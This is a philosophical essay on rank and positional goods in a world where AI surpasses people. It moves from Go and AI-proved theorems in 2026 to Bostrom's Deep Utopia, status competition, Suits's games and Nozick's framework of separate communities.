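Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, is an exception. In 2016 he lost four games to one to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program. When he retired three years later, CNN (2019) quoted him as saying that he would not be at the top even if frantic efforts made him number one, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He thought his single win was probably due to a bug.

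Lee seems to have wanted to be the best player, human or machine, and no human can now satisfy that desire. On a desire theory of well-being, AlphaGo made him worse off even though it did not change his ranking among humans. This is worse than a zero-sum contest between people, because no other person gets to enjoy the first place that people lost to the program.

He lost more than rank, however. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports a 2024 interview in which he said he had retired because he could no longer enjoy playing. He said people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, but much of that awe had disappeared since AI arrived. Audiences may be less impressed by a brilliant move when a program can find it in a second, but a human needs as much ability to find it as before, and by that measure it is still as much of an achievement.

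Kasparov's longer career suggests that losing to a machine need not end a champion's interest in the game. Few players have as much to lose as Lee did, since someone ranked ten-thousandth was never going to be number one and still has the same rivals to beat.

### How professional Go changed

Human Go players improved after machines overtook them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each player's move and after the move the program would have made. If the program's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the human's gives 52 per cent, the human has given up 3 percentage points. The comparison required 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 for each move.

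Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

The average quality of professional play therefore rose, a small version of what Trotsky forecast. This suggests that players can learn a great deal from an opponent they have no hope of beating. Some of the improvement may be memorised, however, since players study with programs at home, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as better online training. The rise also does not show that people improve without rivals, because professionals were still playing one another for titles and prize money.

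### The proofs of 2026

Two people can enjoy playing chess even though a machine would play better. Research mathematics is more vulnerable to machines, because once a machine has proved a theorem, no human can be the first to prove it.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for how fluids flow and is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that month that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error.

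*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with its model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

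### Is solving problems only a proxy?

Before the Riemann proof appeared, many leading mathematicians had objected to how AI companies were using their subject. On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the push to solve problems as a benchmark was harming the subject. More than 7,200 people signed the declaration within five days.

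The medallists argue that mathematicians aim at understanding, and that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it. The proxy used to work well because solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until it could go into a textbook. If a machine produces the solution, people may get the answer without the insight. The medallists also worry that companies announce results too hastily to explain the new methods or cite earlier work properly.

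The Riemann proof seems to fit this worry, though it may yet become readable. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge released no readable paper. Alpöge first said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and put the real figure at 60,000. By the end of November, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had confirmed a version with 76,000 lines of code, less than half a per cent of the original length. Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument much further.

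If understanding is the goal, machines have not taken away the main good that mathematics offers, because any number of people can understand the same proof. Mathematicians are instead losing the positional good of being first.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) says that mathematicians range from those who mainly want to understand, and solve problems as a means to that, to those who mainly want to solve problems, and seek understanding because it helps. He did not want to tell the second group, in which he includes himself, that their temperament was wrong.

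He also gives an example of what people can learn from a problem they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to a third cube, and likewise for every higher power. He wrote down the gaps between successive cubes, then the gaps between those gaps:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- first differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- second differences: 12, 18, 24
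- third differences: 6, 6

He found that taking repeated differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant row of *n*!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This helped him when he later studied difference sequences at school or university, although he had not proved the theorem.

Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, which took nothing away from what Gowers learned. But Gowers did not know about Euler's proof, and he might not have spent those happy hours on the problem if he had been told that a machine had settled the whole question. The chance to be first can therefore motivate people even if being first adds nothing to the value of the work.

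*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, contains shorter replies from M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, and Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind. Doğan agrees that understanding is what matters, but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Nguyen accepts that AI disrupts a system that gives prestige to the first person to solve a hard problem. He compares this to finding longitude at sea, which once brought great rewards and which anyone with a satellite receiver can now do. Sailors are better off for it. The comparison works better for theorems that people want to use than for problems that people want to work on for their own sake.

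### Changing what counts as good mathematics

In Nozick's model of self-esteem, people can respond to defeat by caring more about something else, and mathematicians may be doing this. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, observes in *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that most mathematicians used to admire solving problems more than building theories. Now that AI is better than people at solving some problems, he says, the view has spread that theories were what mattered all along.

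This could be an excuse, but some mathematicians have independent reasons for the view. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his that he knew at once was true and would be straightforward to prove. The hard part was sensing that there should be a theorem of that kind and finding the right definitions to express it.

The strategy also works less well against a machine than against a human rival, because AI may improve at everything. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) thinks it is unwise to reward people for doing what AI still does badly, such as building theories or asking questions, because models improve much faster than universities adapt. He would prefer institutions to aim directly at human understanding.

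*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026), by Qi Guo, a mathematician in Beijing, proposes that people who judge a paper as a human contribution should subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a human did it by hand. If the tools can reproduce six of a paper's ten steps this year and nine next year, the paper would count for four steps now and one next year, although its author did the same work and no other human got any better. Guo's rule may be a sensible way to decide what to pay people for. But it is a flawed measure of how much someone has achieved because, as with a swimming record, the achievement can lose its standing because of what others do.

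In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that mathematicians give up an "ownership culture" built around priority and publication records, and judge one another more by talks, discussion and oral examinations. Machines cannot raise this standard, because whether someone understands a proof does not depend on whether a machine found it first. A university would still have to choose between applicants, so some would still lose out.

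In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) says mathematicians should be comfortable with moving the goalposts, because deciding what matters to people is their job. He calls humans "the ultimate reference point, not a runner being chased". If someone discovered how to make gold, he says, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating when they cut its price. Cheap gold would still conduct electricity, and a theorem likewise stays true and useful when proofs become easy to produce, even if people admire its discoverer less. Braverman acknowledges that some mathematicians treat the subject as a competitive sport, and they may feel much as Lee did.

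### Working with a better machine

The few first-hand accounts are mixed. Miek Messerschmidt, a lecturer in Johannesburg, told Coda Story that Claude had solved within 30 minutes a problem that had stumped him. He was relieved to be spared a dead end, but disconcerted by its speed. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, uses AI models more like assistants, to find references, write code and attempt proofs. He asks two or three other models to look for mistakes in a promising argument before he reads it critically himself. With their help he has started on ideas that he had been putting off for years.

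Alpöge had the most direct experience of being overtaken. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement, which says that he guided the work to the right starting point and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He felt the loss of "a principal guiding light", but he was also amazed, and he writes about Claude's superiority with delight. He had unusual reasons to be pleased, though, because he works for the company that made Claude and will always be linked with the proof.

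An experiment with office tasks suggests why people react so differently. In *The New Social Image* (2026), 50 participants watched videos of an AI system at work and imagined themselves in each scene. The system was either good or bad at its job, and either held back or acted on its own initiative. Participants then rated their self-efficacy, the belief that one can do what a task requires.

| | AI holds back | AI takes the initiative |
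|---|---|---|
| Less competent AI | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| More competent AI | 5.79 | 4.21 |

People's average rating was higher with the more competent AI in both columns, and lower whenever the AI took the initiative. If they had simply measured themselves against the machine, the more competent AI should have lowered their ratings. They also felt less accountable for the work when a competent AI took the initiative (4.53) than when it held back (5.72). This was a small study of imagined situations, and feeling capable with a good tool is different from thinking well of oneself. Still, the results suggest that people may mind losing control of their work more than being worse at it than a machine.

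*The Comparative Trap* (2026) examines whether people who often compare themselves with others are more prone to problematic AI use. It argues that users tend to treat an AI's output as part of their own ability, and then compare what they can do with their AI to what other people can do with theirs. If so, people would still compete with each other once AI is powerful, and those with better tools would have an advantage.

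### The companies were competing

Mathematics did not slow down when machines overtook people, so progress no longer depends on human mathematicians trying to beat one another to a proof. But Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, describes AI companies racing one another to solve the best-known problems to show what their models can do.

The Navier–Stokes result set off a traditional dispute over credit. According to Juhász, some mathematicians were upset that OpenAI joined in after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, were making progress. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denied any ties to other research. Alpöge and Buckmaster then announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

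Even who can receive credit is in dispute. Mathematicians issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) in June, with the support of the International Mathematical Union. Quanta Magazine reported in November that the declaration reserves credit for humans, whereas OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

Competition can motivate people, select the better option and produce many attempts, and AI took over much of the last two. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model made progress on about 9 per cent of them, and nobody had to spend years on the attempts that failed. A proof checker such as Lean can accept a valid proof without comparing it with a rival's. Rivalry between the companies probably supplied the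 motive to pay for this work. A company with no rivals might have spent much less, but nothing that happened in 2026 can settle whether it would have.

Rivalry can also slow research. Juhász says he always thinks twice before discussing unfinished ideas with colleagues, in case someone takes them. Companies have stronger reasons for secrecy. Jim Portegies, a Dutch mathematician, complained to Scientific American that they often withhold key details. Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, a system that solved three hard competition problems in 2024. The results that companies publish can help their rivals. Alpöge's timeline of the advances that led to the Riemann proof begins with a result that OpenAI had announced only six weeks earlier.

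Alessandro Masullo was one of the people who lost this race. He had been working on the Riemann hypothesis for more than a decade, and hurriedly released a 940-page manuscript when Alpöge's proof appeared. Mowshowitz notes that, by Masullo's own account, it is far from ready. Even if he completes it, he will not be first. But a correct proof by a different route could still teach mathematicians something, and at under a thousand pages it might be easier to learn from.

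Younger mathematicians risk not finding jobs as well as being surpassed by machines, and Etingof and Gerovitch say that some are already having second thoughts about entering the field. Without jobs, they would lose income and the chance to develop their talent, regardless of who ranks first. A society could prevent much of this loss by continuing to pay for research posts. Braverman estimates that the United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians, so a country made richer by AI could easily afford to keep them.

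## Bostrom's AI utopia and the goods that stay scarce

Paying a few thousand mathematicians to keep working would use very little of the wealth that AI might create. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a far richer society that has developed superintelligent AI safely and used it well. Machines do all the necessary work, and human nature has become "fully malleable".

Smith explains in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* that Bostrom builds up to this world in stages. A society first becomes well governed, then has abundant resources, and then no longer needs anyone to work. In a "post-instrumental" utopia, people do not even have to brush their teeth, and in a "plastic" one they can reshape themselves however they like. Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia* mentions two of Bostrom's examples: tiny robots that get people fit while they sleep, and brain editing that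 gives them knowledge without study.

Bostrom's main worry is that people would have no purpose if AI could do everything better. But he also accepts that some of them would not get what they want. In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), he describes two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to add 20 metres to get back in front.

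Bostrom thinks rivalry like this helps explain why people still work so much. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people a century later would be several times richer and need to work only about 15 hours a week. People did become much richer, but on Bostrom's rough estimate they work only about a quarter less. They spent most of the gain on consumption, including luxuries meant to match or outdo their neighbours'. Basu (2024) similarly says that Keynes underestimated how hard people compete for wealth and status.

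Bostrom does not think this rivalry would keep people working in his utopia. A billionaire might always want a longer yacht, but would have no reason to hire people to build it if AI could do it better and more cheaply.

### Sea views, status symbols and first place

The economist Thorstein Veblen described competitive spending, which he called conspicuous consumption, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He wrote that no general increase in wealth could satisfy people's desire for it, because each person wants "to excel every one else" (quoted in Alfano and Maffettone, *A world without work?*, 2025).

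Fred Hirsch, another economist, coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), but never defined it clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, takes him to mean scarce goods whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality, at least for some time. This definition covers several things that are easy to confuse.

Some goods, such as Rembrandts and sea views, are scarce by nature, and people would want them even if they didn't care about status. Crowding can also limit a good, as with Sen's quiet beach. Hirsch's example was the suburb that becomes less pleasant as other suburbs cut it off from the countryside.

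Status symbols are different, because people value them for being rare. A factory could make a million more copies of an exclusive watch, but then the watch would no longer be exclusive. High rank is necessarily scarce, since a race has only one first place.

| What people want | Example | Could technology provide it for everyone? | Would people compete for it if nobody cared about status? |
|---|---|---|---|
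| Something scarce by nature | A house by the sea | Only if they accept substitutes | Yes |
| Something valued for being rare | An exclusive watch | No, because wide ownership destroys its value | No |
| Rank itself | First place | No | Only for what comes with it, such as a job |

Many economists instead use Robert Frank's definition, under which a good is positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with similar goods. Tyssedal argues that this leaves out one of Hirsch's main insights, that people can waste effort competing for a fixed supply even if none of them cares about status.

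Suppose a town has 100 households and ten houses by the sea, and every household would pay up to half its income to live in one. If the eleventh-richest household earns £40,000 a year, the ten richest must each pay just over £20,000 a year to outbid it. If every household's income rises tenfold, everyone can afford more food and clothes, but the price of living by the sea rises to just over £200,000 a year and the same ten households live there.

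Hirsch thought that growth disappoints people because, once they have enough food and clothing, they turn to goods that growth cannot make more plentiful. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* suggests that this could continue in an AI utopia, with housing absorbing much of the new wealth because land would still be limited.

But this kind of shortage need not divide people into winners and losers. If the households took turns, each could spend about five weeks a year by the sea. Tyssedal also notes that a fixed supply matters little when people have good substitutes. A perfect virtual beach might satisfy someone who wants to hear the waves, though not someone who wants the real coast.

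Hirsch called competition for positional goods zero-sum, but Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, argues that "win-lose" is usually more accurate. In a win-lose contest, one person can gain only if another loses, but the gain and the loss need not be equal. In her example, Ana and Ben both want to lead their party. If each spends an extra year studying to improve their chances, one still wins and the other still loses, but they have used up two years between them. The argument from standing shows that not everyone can come first even if contests are only win-lose, but it would show that they leave total well-being unchanged only if they were zero-sum.

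### A machine that makes everything free

Vincenzo Alfano, an economist, and Pietro Maffettone, a philosopher, disagree with Bostrom about work. They think people would still work because they want status, and they argue this by imagining an "all you can want machine" that produces any good or service at no cost.

At first only some people have the machine. The goods they want most become free, while goods that still need human labour become relatively expensive, as haircuts do when factories become more productive. Employers may want fewer workers during this period.

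Eventually everyone would have a machine, and the price of whatever it can make would fall to zero. A pair of Prada trainers that now costs €870 would no longer impress anyone, because anyone could have an identical pair. But each person would still have only 24 hours in a day. Alfano and Maffettone therefore expect status seekers to want things that take up other people's time, such as hand-made furniture or personal service. People would still have to work to provide these.

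Workers could get almost everything else free, so employers would have to pay them largely with other people's time. Money would still be useful, because a violin teacher who wants a hand-made table might not find a carpenter who wants violin lessons. Inequality would also remain, because some people's time would be in greater demand. A singer who gave a one-hour concert to 200 people and charged each of them half an hour of work would earn 100 hours of other people's time.

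As evidence, Alfano and Maffettone point out that machines have turned hand-made clothes and furniture into luxuries. They also mention a British shirtmaker that will embroider a customer's initials on a machine-made shirt to make it look hand-made.

### Would the desire for status keep people in work?

The argument depends on people continuing to want status as much as they do now. Alfano and Maffettone cite a 2015 review in which Anderson and colleagues concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive, found across cultures and personalities. This is good evidence about people as they are, but much weaker evidence about people in a plastic utopia, who could edit their motives. The thought experiment therefore fits the earlier stages of Bostrom's world better than the last.

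It also assumes that people will show their status through what they consume, but they often show it in other ways. Chess players have ratings, and the kibbutz gave its most respected members important posts instead of higher pay. Veblen himself thought that aristocrats had displayed their leisure before the urban middle classes began to display their purchases. In a society where nobody has to work, people could again show status by what they do with their own time. A woman who practises the violin for ten years uses a lot of scarce human time without having to employ anyone.

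The embroidered shirts also count against the argument. If customers are content with a shirt that only looks hand-made, the machine could supply it. Human labour would confer status only if people could check where a product came from or watch the work being done, as at a concert. Alfano and Maffettone concede that their argument would fail altogether if the machine could copy people, because human time would no longer be scarce.

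Still, people may want human time for reasons other than status. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, gives the example of a wedding speech. The couple might be disappointed to learn that their friend had asked an AI to write it, however good it was. Bostrom agrees that such cases are common and allows some exceptions to his claim that nobody would need human labour. So Bostrom disagrees with Alfano and Maffettone mainly about how much work would remain.

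Alfano and Maffettone are fairly optimistic that this work would be good for people, because workers who can get their necessities free can refuse bad jobs. But if everyone worked ten hours a week making status symbols for one another, some people would rise in rank and others would fall, the average rank would stay the same, and everyone would lose ten hours of free time. Unless they enjoyed the work or the products, they would be better off if they all agreed to stop.

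### Restraining the contest

Frank has long argued for taxes on consumption to restrain this kind of waste. Imagine two neighbours who can each work ten hours a week to buy hand-made furniture. Being ahead of the other is worth 15 hours of free time to each of them, and being behind is as bad as losing 15 hours. The results for one neighbour are:

| | The other does not buy | The other buys |
|---|---|---|
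| Does not buy | 0 | −15 |
| Buys | 15 − 10 = 5 | −10 |

Each neighbour does better by buying, whatever the other does. So both buy, neither gets ahead, and each has lost ten hours for nothing. If a tax raised the price of the furniture from ten hours' work to 16, buying would give −1 in the left-hand column and −16 in the right-hand one, so neither would buy or have to pay the tax. The neighbours could also promise each other not to buy, but each would be tempted to break the promise.

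Landes (2013), in *Positional Concerns and Institutions*, thinks the best reasons for a government to intervene are wasted resources and the effects of status on equality. He is less convinced by arguments that status seeking is envious or makes people unhappy.

This remedy reduces the resources people put into the contest but does not change who loses. If a law halved the length of every yacht, the two billionaires would have yachts of 105 and 100 metres, and one of them would still be disappointed. A tax would also be hard to design once most goods were free. The government would have to tax the use of other people's time, and it could not easily tell whether someone takes music lessons because they love them or to impress the neighbours.

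### Changing the desire

In a plastic utopia, people could change what they want instead. If two billionaires each wanted the biggest yacht, they could replace that desire with a desire for one at least 200 metres long, which everyone could satisfy if there were enough materials and harbours. Only one of them would have to change, because the other could then have the biggest yacht without disappointing anybody. A less drastic edit would keep the pleasure of winning and remove the pain of being behind.

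Landes points out that envy can be a sign of injustice, which is a reason to be careful with such edits. If a man gets a promotion only because he is the boss's son, a colleague who envies him has a legitimate complaint. Editing the envy away would make the colleague feel better but leave the favouritism in place. This is a serious objection to a government or employer editing other people's desires, but it hardly applies to a billionaire who edits their own to stop thinking about yachts.

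Other people may reject altering the brain to produce happiness. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that this can feel like cheating, and that a utopia would not be complete until it had satisfied people who feel this way. They could decline the edits, but then they would still have the desires that not everyone can satisfy.

Changing people's desire for status would also do nothing about goods that are scarce by nature. The households in the seaside town were not competing for status, so they would still have to share the sea views.

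### Keeping the contests worth having

A society might also decide that some contests are good in themselves. The Economist reports that Bostrom sees some competition as only a failure to coordinate, but thinks that some, such as sport, has intrinsic value. He gives golf as an example of an activity people could keep. Players aim to get a ball into 18 holes, but may use only a golf club. Utopians could likewise take up goals that must be reached without an AI's help.

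*Book Review* raises a problem for sport in such a world. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict exactly how much each person could lift after two years, the competition might test only who missed the fewest training sessions. If people could buy new bodies, the richest competitor might buy the best one, and the real contest would be over which bodies to allow.

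This objection is stronger against championships than against sport in general. Most marathon runners know they will not win and enjoy the race anyway. Organisers could also give everyone the same equipment, as some sailing races do with boats, and perhaps even the same kind of body. But a fair contest still has losers, so this remedy works only if people can accept losing.

### Lineages that keep multiplying

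These remedies assume that a society can choose how much competition to have. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that it may not be able to. He says Bostrom recognises two limits on what people could control, positional goods and other people, but underestimates how much they matter.

Evolution needs only traits that offspring inherit and that affect how many offspring there are. An advanced AI that could copy itself would meet both conditions. If its descendants multiplied faster than they died, their number would grow exponentially, and they would eventually compete for resources even with beings that had no interest in reproducing. For example, someone who wanted to turn a mountain into sweets might have to compete for it with 10,000 other superintelligences.

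Expanding into space would not solve this. Even if a civilisation spread at almost the speed of light, the volume it occupied would grow only with the cube of time. Between its 1,000th and 2,000th years, that volume would grow eightfold (2³). A population that doubled every century would become 1,024 times as large (2¹⁰), so each member would have 1/128 as much space as before. Slower reproduction would only delay the problem. If the population doubled once every 1,000 years, the same drop in space per member would happen between years 10,000 and 20,000.

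Schwitzgebel does not predict hostile competition, since evolution often rewards cooperation and might favour kindness or artistic taste. He also thinks the competition would give people something to strive for, which would solve Bostrom's problem of purpose. But people would lose their unlimited control over their surroundings and might have less of everything in absolute terms. His argument therefore differs from the argument from standing, because a crowded population would be short of space and energy even if nobody cared about rank.

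Bostrom accepts that abundance depends on controlling population. According to Smith, he thinks this would require cooperation between countries. Bostrom also thinks AI might make it possible to coordinate the whole world. Schwitzgebel answers that a future without competition would be unstable, since a single fast-growing lineage would be enough to restart competition.

A well-coordinated society could probably stop such a lineage while it was small and nearby, but stopping one that had left would be harder. If a ship departed at 99.99 per cent of the speed of light and its home planet sent new orders a year later, the message would take about 10,000 years to catch up. The society would therefore have to build lasting limits on reproduction into every ship before departure. Nobody knows whether that is possible, so Schwitzgebel has identified a serious risk to a plastic utopia but has not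 shown that such a utopia must fail.

### Incoherent or incomplete?

A utopia is incoherent if its description requires something impossible. A utopia in which every desire is satisfied would be incoherent if two people each wanted to own the biggest yacht, because no technology could satisfy both. Bostrom says explicitly that a solved world would leave some preferences unsatisfied, so positional scarcity makes his utopia incomplete rather than incoherent.

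The remaining scarcity matters most on a desire theory of well-being, for people who want above all to be first and do not want to lose that desire. Some of them would be disappointed in any society, but a society could still give them long, healthy and interesting lives, which most people with that desire have never had.

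## Games and separate communities as designs for a utopia

Bostrom counts sport among the contests worth keeping once machines do all the work. The philosopher Bernard Suits had gone further in his dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978), arguing that people with every need met would spend their lives playing games, and that this is the ideal of human existence. John Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), describes Suits's utopia as a place where anyone who needs a house only has to think about it, and mind-reading machines build it.

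Suits summed up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", a definition that Research Outreach quotes. His full definition has four parts:

1. Players have a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball through a hoop.
2. They use only the means that the rules permit.
3. The rules forbid efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. In basketball, to take an example from Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia*, nobody may use a ladder.
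4. The players accept the rules just because the rules make the activity possible.

In a passage quoted in Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games*, a man called Smith wants to travel from A to C, and the quickest way is through B. Someone tells him he may not go through B. He asks whether there are dragons there, but there are none. Smith knows nothing of games, so the rule makes no sense to him, but Jones, who is racing a rival to C, would object if anyone abolished it.

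Losing such a race does very little harm. Jones did not need to be at C, so if he arrives second he still has everything he had before, as well as the run he wanted. In Trotsky's future, the engineer whose canal design loses the vote has more to regret, because he thought his canal would be better for everyone.

Suits reached his conclusion by elimination. He thought that art, love, friendship and science all depend on scarcity, whereas games can create their own. A pack of cards has only four aces, however rich the players are. The philosopher Thomas Hurka accepts only the weaker claim that playing games is one good among many. This is easier to believe, since two people who lack nothing could surely still enjoy each other's company.

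### Would a life of games feel pointless?

Suits raised this objection himself. He imagined John Striver, who builds houses by hand, and William Seeker, who works on scientific problems that computers have already solved. Both are playing games, because they have chosen a less efficient method than the one available. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper foresees that people like them will decide that a life of mere games is not worth living. They will persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better and old problems need solving again, and eventually they will ban the machines.

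Striver may be right that his houses make no difference to anyone, but this does not show that building them is a waste of his time. Rereading a favourite novel is useless in the same sense. Many people kept playing chess after computers surpassed them, which suggests that an activity can hold people's interest without being useful. But most chess players also have jobs and families, and nobody has tested what happens when people have only games.

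Yorke (2019) raises a different objection in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*. If people in utopia played games like ours, they would eventually get bored. If they played games so different from ours that we cannot imagine them, we have no reason to believe that playing them is the ideal of existence. Suits also worried about boredom. His posthumous sequel, *Return of the Grasshopper*, presents humanity, according to its publisher, as caught in a cycle of hardship when goods are scarce and boredom when they are plentiful.

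One reply is that people already play what Suits called open games, which have no goal that ends them. Two table-tennis players trying to keep a rally going as long as possible are playing one, and so are children making up a story together. Such games can change for as long as the players have ideas. They also matter for the argument from standing, because the players in the rally succeed or fail together. The philosopher Steffen Borge doubts that such games would hold people's interest.

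The worry about boredom is much stronger if people live forever. A person with sixty years of leisure could not exhaust chess, let alone every other game. Yorke also defends a more modest version of Suits's idea, in which utopia is a guide for designing better games now. He connects this version to perfectionism, so a good game would develop the players' capacities.

### Danaher's utopia of games

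Danaher builds on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that work makes most people miserable, and that they would flourish more if they spent their time inventing games and exploring virtual worlds. He also considers a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with technology to keep up with machines. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects this option because it would make people too dependent on technology and still require them to work.

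Synapse Analytics' *Automation of Labor* explains that Danaher counts almost any unnecessary work as a "game", and that games can replace the good things about a job by giving people goals, an identity and ways to improve. A carpenter who no longer needs an income could keep making tables as a game. Vector's *Automation and Utopia* reports that Danaher combines this with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. People could then lose every game and still have enough to live on.

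The reviewer in Vector asks what would happen to a nation where escape became prominent in the culture. Danaher had already discussed such worries in Philosophical Disquisitions (2016). Critics pointed to Japan's *hikikomori*, who withdraw from work and relationships into their rooms. Danaher answered with research on young American men, who were working less and playing more video games but reported being happier. The percentage who said they were happy rose from the low 80s to the high 80s over about fifteen years.

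This is weak evidence that a whole society of players would be happy. Something other than games may have made the men happier, and parents may have supported those who played more because they could not find work. The figures also don't show whether the men were developing their talents.

A utopia of games would not by itself produce new medicines. If people competed only in games, machines or a few volunteers would have to make the useful discoveries. The mathematics of 2026 suggests that machines could make many of them, but someone would still have to decide what to look for, and people absorbed in virtual worlds might leave that decision to whoever owned the machines.

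### Nozick's framework for utopia

Danaher also draws on Nozick, who thought that no single way of life would suit everyone. To show this, he listed about forty people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Picasso and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asked readers to describe the society that would be best for all of them. Nozick concluded that utopia should be a framework in which people can found, join and leave many communities. Some might share everything equally, as a kibbutz does, and others might ban certain books, but none could force outsiders to join.

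He derived the framework from a thought experiment in which you can imagine any world and live in it, but its inhabitants can do the same. If you make yourself an absolute monarch, your subjects will imagine a world with all of them but not you, and move there. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. A second post from Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) sets out the resulting definition, that a world is a utopia if and only if it is stable, and notes that this relies entirely on the inhabitants' judgement.

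Communities can't be stable if everyone insists on being ahead of others at the same thing. Suppose 100 people live together, and each will leave if they fall below the community's median at music. The worst 50 musicians leave and found their own community. Half of each community is now below its new median, so both split again, and after a few more rounds everybody lives alone.

Nozick saw that stable communities could not consist of people "competing for primacy along the same dimensions". He expected these communities to bring together people with different talents who enjoy one another's abilities, like the members of Rawls's orchestra. He also thought people would rather live among others as gifted as themselves than be the only gifted person in a mediocre group. If he was right, people care about more than rank, since they would rank first in the mediocre group.

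Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that a system of separate communities can in principle satisfy everyone's preferences about their own community's institutions, but not everyone's preferences about other people's communities. If one group wants everybody to live as monks and another wants nobody to, no framework can satisfy both. Bader therefore leaves out preferences about others when he asks whether a society counts as utopian. A wish to outrank the whole world has the same problem, so the framework allows for a utopia only if such wishes do not count.

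### Competition between communities

Nozick's framework also offers an answer to the argument from stagnation. He thought that people and their relationships are too complicated for anyone to design the best society from theory alone. Communities should instead try out different ideas, and people should leave or modify the communities they dislike. Good ideas would spread, and communities with bad ideas would lose members. Communities would compete, as firms do in Hayek's market, but when one failed its members could move to another.

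Moving can be hard, though. Nozick admitted that "If you don't like it here, leave" is harsher than advice not to join, because someone who has lived in a place for decades has friends and roots there. Bader adds that a community may keep its members only because leaving would be too hard for them, in which case its stability does not show that they like it. Some kibbutz members may have been in this position.

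Some people may also find that no community wants them. In Nozick's thought experiment, communities bid for members, and each person ends up with what their presence adds. Suppose nine people produce 90 units a year and would produce 97 with a tenth member. The nine can offer the newcomer up to 7 units without losing anything. But if all ten share equally, each gets 9.7 units, and the nine have a reason to refuse the newcomer because they each had 10 before. The kibbutzim had this problem with less productive applicants.

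Nozick partly answers this by pointing out that people can benefit from a community without making its other members worse off, for example by having company. A community may also agree unanimously to share equally, or its members may give away some of their own income. But he does not guarantee that anyone will. Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, says that Nozick's minimal state, with its unrestricted market, would be a nightmare for many people who are old, sick or poor. He also doubts that the framework would produce much variety, and expects one kind of capitalism to prevail. A basic income like the one Danaher favours would help with both problems, because people could afford to join communities that earn little. However, Nozick would object to paying for it with compulsory taxes.

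### Ten thousand first places

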